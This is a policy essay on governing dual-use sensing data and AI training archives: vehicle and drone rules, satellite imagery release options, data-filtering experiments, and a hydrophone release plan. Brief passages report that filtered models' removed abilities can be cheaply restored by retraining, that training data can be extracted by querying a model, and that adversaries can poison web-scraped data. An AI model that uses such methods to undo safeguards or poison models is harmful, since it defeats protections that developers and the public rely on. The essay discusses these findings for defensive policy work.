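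The bureau replied that it wanted to act before anyone caused harm, and that a foreign government might accept a conflict if the advantage was large enough. It also pointed to Chinese laws that can compel companies to help the security services and often forbid them to reveal the request. A carmaker's good intentions would not protect its customers from this. The bureau had considered regulating six vehicle systems, including batteries and driver assistance, but cut the list to two after companies objected. If the government had wanted only to block imports, it could have kept all six, and it probably would not have approved Volvo or made Ford apply for permission.

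These arguments justify the vehicle rule better than the drone restrictions. The vehicle rule focuses on equipment that could give access to two named governments. Autonomy Global's *FCC Public Notice on UAS and UAS Critical Components* lists unauthorised surveillance and data theft among the reasons for the drone restrictions, but neither risk explains why a drone from an allied country should face the same ban as one from China. Wanting to build up American factories for wartime would explain it, but the government should defend that as an industrial aim.

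Congress may blur the distinction for cars too. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes a bill with ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. A small Chinese shareholding does not by itself give anyone access to a car's recordings. The bureau could address some of the suspicion by publishing a short reason for each permission it grants or refuses, with trade secrets removed. Other companies could then see which safeguards were enough, and critics could check whether the bureau treated similar companies alike.

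## Releasing or withholding datasets used to train AI

Rules on cars and drones affect who may record a street, but the recordings often end up in large archives that AI developers want to copy. Suppose a national mapping agency holds twenty years of images of its country at half-metre resolution, and its staff have labelled the buildings, roads and vehicles in them. Companies and universities ask for the whole archive to train models. The agency has checked the archive for sensitive material and found that most of it is harmless, but that images of air bases and labels on military vehicles could help an attacker.

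The agency can release the archive in several ways, but experiments in other fields suggest that the most important choice is whether to release the labels. Developers can often buy similar images elsewhere, and if they have labeled examples, they can cheaply teach a finished model what its makers left out.

### Six release options

| Option | What the agency does | What developers lose | Can the agency tighten it later? |
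|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Posts everything for download | Nothing | No |
| Reduced detail | Publishes 3-metre copies | Cars and other small objects | Only for new images |
| Delay | Publishes each image after two years | Recent changes | Only for new images |
| Removal | Cuts out the bases, or deletes the military labels | Examples of whatever it removed | Only for new images |
| Vetted access | Gives copies to developers it has checked | Time, and the freedom to share | Only for new applicants and new images |
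| Code brought to the data | Runs developers' programs on its own computers | Their own copy, and perhaps the model | Yes |

Delaying a dataset's release does little to limit its use for training AI, because old pictures of aircraft are still useful for that. Cutting bases out of the imagery leaves gaps that show where the bases are, and software can list every gap in a national archive within minutes. Deleting the military labels avoids this problem, because nothing marks an unlabelled image of a base as different from the rest of the archive.

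Vetted access treats the archive as what economists call a club good, meaning that one member's use leaves no less for the others and the owner can exclude outsiders. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, apply the idea to battlefield data. Their example is a drone's flight log from a war zone, which records the effects of enemy signal jamming and so helps engineers build drones that withstand it. They want defence ministries, rather than private contractors, to control access to such data. They reviewed the policies of NATO members and of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Only Germany, the UK and the US had published policies for controlling battlefield data, and only the US had one for using it to develop AI.

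A mapping agency could run a similar club for researchers, although restricting access can bring export-control obligations that open publication avoids. The club's main weakness is that every member holds a copy, so one careless member can leak the archive. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) lists tools that could help. An owner can mark each copy to trace leaks, plant fake records that expose a thief who uses them, and limit how much each person downloads. Download limits don't suit AI training, however, because an honest developer needs the whole archive, so their downloads look much like a thief's. With a limit of one terabyte a day, copying a 500-terabyte archive would take more than 16 months.

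Bringing the code to the data avoids copying the data. In a "trusted research environment", approved users send in their programs, and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY in England gives researchers access to health records this way. A health researcher usually takes away a table of averages, but an AI developer wants to take away a model, which retains much of the information in the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar developers from removing the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, but would let them use those models inside the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the health examples do not involve large training runs, which would need special computing clusters or a deal with a cloud company.

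*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026) discusses two further options. An owner can release synthetic data, meaning artificial maps or images that resemble the real ones without showing real places. Good synthetic data is hard to make because it must preserve which things appear next to each other as well as how common each one is. If a synthetic airfield had a runway that ended in a lake, for example, a model trained on it would learn a false pattern. Alternatively, several owners can each train a copy of a model on their own data and share only the changes to the model, a method called federated learning. This works less well when the regions differ, as Norwegian forest and Egyptian desert do, because averaging the changes can erase what each copy learned about its own region.

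### GPS errors and shuttle elevation data

The United States has twice published a coarse version of valuable location data while keeping a finer one for its armed forces. During the 1990s, for example, it deliberately added small timing errors to the civilian GPS signal. GPS works by timing radio signals, which travel 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so these errors could put a civilian receiver off by as much as 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors.

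Civilians soon found a way to remove the errors too. A receiver at a surveyed point has a known position, so it can calculate the error and radio a correction to nearby receivers, which suffer almost the same error. The US Coast Guard broadcast such corrections for shipping, restoring accuracy that another part of the government had deliberately removed. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, US forces had too few military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon temporarily switched the errors off. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian positions became up to ten times more accurate overnight. The military planned instead to block the signal in particular regions when necessary.

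The second case, a US restriction on elevation data, lasted longer. In February 2000 the space shuttle Endeavour used radar to measure the height of about 80% of the world's land in 11 days. The US government published a height roughly every 30 metres for its own territory but only every 90 metres for other countries, a ninth as many points. It began releasing the 30-metre data for the rest of the world in 2014, starting with Africa. Japan and NASA had published 30-metre heights from another instrument in 2009, but these were noisier. Meanwhile, flood planners outside the US had worked with a free grid that could miss an embankment 20 metres wide.

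It is hard to say what either restriction prevented. The GPS restriction failed because users could calculate the missing accuracy themselves. The restriction on height data had some effect until a substitute appeared, because nobody could calculate the missing heights from the 90-metre grid. The mapping agency should therefore ask whether users could restore the detail it removes.

AI can partly restore the detail that coarse data leave out. Because detailed elevation data for the United States were public, a developer could train a model on pairs of fine and coarse American maps, then use it to sharpen coarse maps of other countries. The model might add a believable valley, but it could not recover an embankment that the coarse grid had missed. Satellite images have the same limit. Yang and colleagues describe MetaEarth, a model that generates satellite images at several resolutions, and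 the detail it adds is plausible rather than observed. Reducing detail therefore still protects particular objects, such as the aircraft parked at a base today.

### Why AI weakens limits on single images

Restricting one kind of image is less effective when a model can use several kinds of data. An optical image shows the colour and material of a surface, while radar shows more about its structure. Yang and colleagues describe models trained on matching pairs of optical and radar images. If the mapping agency blurs its optical images of a base, a developer may still have sharp radar images of it from a private company.

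The missing information may even come from data other than images. Subramanian and Jain recall the 2018 discovery that a map of combined exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the locations of military bases and how people moved around them, although no single jogger's route had given a base away.

In mid-2026, general AI models were still poor at combining drone and ground-level views of a scene. *AeroGround* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,250 questions about simulated pairs of such pictures. A model might have to find the same car in both, or work out what a wall was hiding. The best model answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 93.3% for humans and 24.6% for random guessing. Companies have released stronger models since then, so this gap with humans is a poor basis for a lasting policy.

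In the same experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 9,475 simulated examples, and its score rose only from 33.3% to 35.5%. The test pictures were also simulated, so the gain on real pictures might be even smaller. If gains are similarly small on other tasks, simulated data is not yet a good substitute for a real archive.

Removing labels also protects less than it used to, because a developer can train a small add-on to a foundation model with only a few examples, without changing the model's weights. If an expert needs a minute to outline and name each aircraft, 10,000 labels take about a month of full-time work, but 200 take an afternoon. The *TESSERA v2* results on civilian tasks suggest that small numbers of labels may often be enough.

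A model still works after its developer loses access to the training data. Suppose a mapping agency finds that a vetted company works for a hostile army and cancels the company's access to its images. The company can delete the images, as its contract requires, and keep using the detector it trained on them. Contracts should therefore cover trained models as well as images, although the agency would struggle to enforce this abroad.

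### Experiments with filtered training data

Developers can partly test whether withholding data limits a model by removing material on a dangerous subject, training the model on the rest, and measuring what it can still do.

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), it removed this material from both the training text and the practice tasks used later in training, but kept general coding skills. The company then tested how well the model found and exploited software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

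The removals thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the skill in place. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, and that an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7%. General progress therefore added about five times as many points as the removals took away, and anyone who wanted the missing ability could download the DeepSeek model instead. The effect was probably small because a model that is good at writing and repairing code has already learned a lot about how code fails.

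Filtering had a larger effect on factual knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text from which they had removed biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models did no worse on general knowledge but much worse on questions about the removed subjects, scoring no better than chance in one question format.

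The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant scientific text. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. But the filtered models could answer using a relevant passage included in the prompt. None of the safeguards the researchers tested withstood extra training combined with such passages.

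They also tried teaching the models false biology, which made little difference and sometimes improved the models' scores on the removed subjects. This result is a reason for archive owners not to mislabel aircraft on purpose, since false labels would harm honest users and might not stop anyone else.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the mapping agency's problem, because its models were specialised. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how closely the models' predictions of the effects of mutations on a protein matched laboratory results, on a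 scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Gain in score from the smallest model to the largest | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering therefore reduced the larger models' scores more, almost entirely on the subject the researchers had removed. But the average drop combines very different results for different viruses. The largest model's score fell by 0.342 on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on influenza's family.

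The researchers could also reverse the effect cheaply. Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of their performance. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Resistance to retraining can therefore seem much stronger when measured in training steps than in dollars.

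These prices exclude the cost of finding the data, since most viral sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They trained only one model for each combination of model size and dataset, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to do harm.

### From proteins to aircraft

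None of these experiments used images or sound, so they can only suggest what would happen with sensing data. Moonshot's result suggests that withholding data does little to stop a model from gaining a skill that follows from general training. The protein result suggests that withholding is more effective when the skill requires particular examples, but only while those examples are hard to get.

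Military image analysis involves both kinds of skill. A model trained on thousands of images of airliners will probably detect an aircraft parked at an air base, even if its developers removed every air base from the training set. Identifying the type of fighter is more likely to require examples, though related data may still help. When Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap on one set of tests, though only 33% on another. Labelled images of airliners might similarly teach a model part of what it needs to recognise bombers.

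The mapping agency has one advantage over the biologists, because its expert labels of military vehicles may exist nowhere else, while viral sequences are in public databases. If the agency withholds its labels, no developer can train on them, whereas a developer that filters its training data changes only its own model. But an army with recent images and a few experts can make new labels. It could also put reference photographs of a fighter jet in a model's prompt and ask which aircraft in a new image matches, much as the researchers gave their filtered models a passage to read.

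A simple test could measure how much withholding images of air bases would slow an attacker. A developer would train the same geospatial model twice, once with the images and once without, and count how many labels each version needs to recognise nine out of ten aircraft. At a minute per label, an expert working for the attacker would need less than two extra hours if the second version required 100 more labels, and about two extra months if it required 20,000 more.

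Until somebody runs such a test, the agency has a good case for withholding the expert military labels but a weak one for excluding ordinary images of bases from a training set. It may still have to restrict recent or very sharp images of those bases, because people can use them without training a model.

### Separating military AI from commercial models

The filtering experiments address the danger that a model might learn a harmful skill. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) are more concerned about the people whose data a model was trained on. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

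"Mind the Gap" (Khlaaf et al., 2024) argues that governments have concentrated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected how armies already use it to watch people and choose targets. It cites Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that relied on personal data and, according to the paper, facilitated a large civilian death toll in Gaza. Commercial foundation models also train on personal data, which developers collect from the web or buy from brokers. The paper argues that this links the data behind targeted advertising to military target lists.

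They add that restricting a model's weights would not break that link, because attackers can recover some training data just by querying the model. Trying to erase a person's record afterwards can expose it further. In research they cite, an attacker reconstructed the erased record from the changes made during erasure.

They therefore want policymakers to address the personal data in commercial models' training sets, and to make limits on selling such data also cover models trained on it. They point out that the executive order behind the US rule on location data restricted the data but not the models. They also want governments to consider building military models without relying on commercial ones. This would also protect the armed forces, because an enemy can plant harmful examples in web pages that commercial developers collect, and the developers cannot trace all their data to its source.

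The evidence for the link is indirect. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel and Lavender are not foundation models. An army that wants to follow someone would learn more from a broker's phone records than from fragments extracted from a chatbot, so limiting the sale of those records seems more urgent than limiting the models.

Separation would also deprive a military model of much of the data it needs to recognise roads, weather and ordinary vehicles, because most pictures of those are civilian. The protein experiment suggests that developers can remove a narrow subject without much damage to a model's other abilities, but excluding all commercial sources would remove far more data. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data through its answers. Separation at home also would not stop a foreign army from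 adapting an open commercial model.

They also write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. But Moonshot removed hacking material from its model's training data, and the model still solves 81% of hacking tasks. Unless the company missed a great deal of that material, this result makes the claim harder to defend.

The privacy argument applies to only some sensor data. Street images contain faces and number plates, which the mapping agency should blur before any release, but a table of ocean temperatures contains no personal information. The proposal to restrict a model along with its training data is more widely useful. Barring a company from sending an archive of labelled images of fighter aircraft abroad protects little if the company may still export the detector it trained on them.

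### Grading data by risk

Biologists have done more than geographers to work out what protection different kinds of training data need. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The last column of the table below shows one possible way to adapt them to sensing data.

| Level | Biological data | Main control | Possible sensing equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly everything | None required | Land cover, ocean temperature |
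| 1 | Genetic and protein data from viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a log of users | Recent sharp images of air bases |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or evade detection | Proof of identity | The same images with aircraft outlined |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment | The same images with military types named |
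| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance | Sensor logs from real military operations |

The levels apply only to new data, since older data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers then need to share data quickly.

The authors draw four lessons from earlier US rules on research:

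- The definitions should be clear enough that two laboratories with similar data reach the same answer.
- The body that enforces the rules should be independent of both scientists and their funders.
- Researchers should get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal.
- The rules should cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

The arrangement for seismometers in the United States has the deadline but not the appeal, and it covers only one agency's projects.

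*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* assigns higher levels of restriction to data that describes what a virus does than to genetic sequences, on the assumption that a model is unlikely to learn this from sequences alone. The paper openly questions that assumption, and some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If that becomes common, the levels will be in the wrong order. The equivalent levels for sensing data have the same weakness, because they assume that labels teach a model much more than images do.

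Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for narrow controls. For their second-largest model, removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the dataset) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent check on the proposal.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a wider set of controls. Developers would classify their training data by risk and leave out restricted pathogen sequences. They would also match access to each finished model to the user's needs, with options ranging from free download to access for vetted researchers to use only over the internet. The review relies mainly on controls outside the model because biological models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request. Most models that analyse satellite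 images also cannot refuse requests.

The two proposals complement each other because assigning levels to data works best before anyone has trained on it, while controls on models are needed for data that is already public. Levels should come first for the mapping agency's labels, which nobody outside the agency has seen.

Any system of access levels adapted from biological data to sensing data would need expiry dates, because an image of a base loses its sensitivity much faster than a virus's genetic sequence does. Labels that name aircraft types should keep their access level until the aircraft leave service or similar labels become public.

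### A release plan for an ocean-sound archive

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California publishes sound recorded on the seabed. MBARI's *Open Acoustic Data* reports that one hydrophone, sampling 256,000 times a second, produces about 2 terabytes a month. Anyone can download the original recordings, and the institute also publishes smaller copies with 16,000 and 2,000 samples a second. In April 2022, users in 11 countries accessed nearly 2 petabytes, about 12 times the volume of seven years of recordings.

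Suppose another institute has run one hydrophone off a different coast for seven years and released none of the recordings. It has about 168 terabytes of them, and AI developers want them all to train models that recognise sounds.

Reducing the detail of underwater recordings would be the wrong choice, because the usual method, lowering the sampling rate, removes high frequencies and keeps low ones. A copy with 2,000 samples a second contains sounds up to 1,000 hertz, so it loses dolphin clicks but keeps the low tones of propellers and engines that a navy would want to hide. Removing the low frequencies instead would protect submarines but also remove fin whale calls. Delaying release would not help much either, since a submarine may sound the same for years.

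The better plan is to publish the recordings in full after naval review, on terms like these:

1. The institute sends the navy the copy with 2,000 samples a second, which takes up about 1.3 terabytes for all seven years. If the navy also wants to look for sonar pulses above 1,000 hertz, it gets the larger copy, of about 10 terabytes.
2. The navy has 90 days for the old recordings and 14 days for each new batch. It may remove only the sounds of naval vessels and sonar, and only for the hours and frequencies concerned. The institute makes the same cuts in the originals.
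3. The institute then publishes everything else at full detail, with labels for whales, earthquakes, rain and merchant ships. If the navy misses a deadline, the institute publishes without its answer.
4. If the institute has labels that name naval vessels, it keeps them in a secure environment. Approved researchers can run programs on them there, but cannot take away the labels or any model trained on them.

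The deadlines are realistic if the navy uses its own records to pick out the hours when its vessels were nearby. At the observatory off Vancouver Island, the military diverted about 4% of the data. The same share of seven years of recordings is about 2,450 hours, which ten people could listen to in about six weeks.

Full vetting would add little security to recordings that the navy has already cleared, and it would put off many users. Few of the people who accessed MBARI's 2 petabytes of data would have applied to a committee first. Letting users run code where the data is stored is still worth offering as a convenience, because downloading 168 terabytes takes about 16 days even at a gigabit per second.

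Several developments would justify a different plan:

| What changes | How the plan should change |
|---|---|
| The institute adds hydrophones with synchronised clocks | Review the combined recordings, because they can show where a vessel was |
| Tests show that a model trained on the cleared recordings detects submarines much better | Restrict the recordings that cause the improvement |
| A war begins nearby | Delay new recordings for a fixed period, with a date for reconsidering |
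| Another country publishes similar recordings of the same waters | Shorten the review |
| The navy often removes far more than 4% | Ask an independent scientist with security clearance to check what it removes |

A recording from one hydrophone can show that a vessel passed but usually not where it was. Software can help locate the vessel by comparing when the same sound reached several hydrophones. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in water, so if it arrives at one hydrophone two seconds earlier than at another, the vessel was about 3 kilometres closer to the first. A review that checks each recording separately might therefore approve a set that reveals the vessel's route.

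The submarine test needs the navy's help, because only the navy has enough recordings of its own vessels to measure how much the institute's recordings improve detection. The navy could train one model with the institute's recordings and one without, then compare how many of its submarines each detects. It could keep the scores secret and tell the institute only which recordings to withhold, but an outside scientist with clearance should be able to check the result.

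The plan suits an unreleased archive. Withdrawing old recordings from an archive that has been open for years, such as MBARI's, would mainly hinder researchers who had not yet downloaded them. If a test found a danger in such an archive, the owner could reduce it more by reviewing new recordings and withholding new labels.
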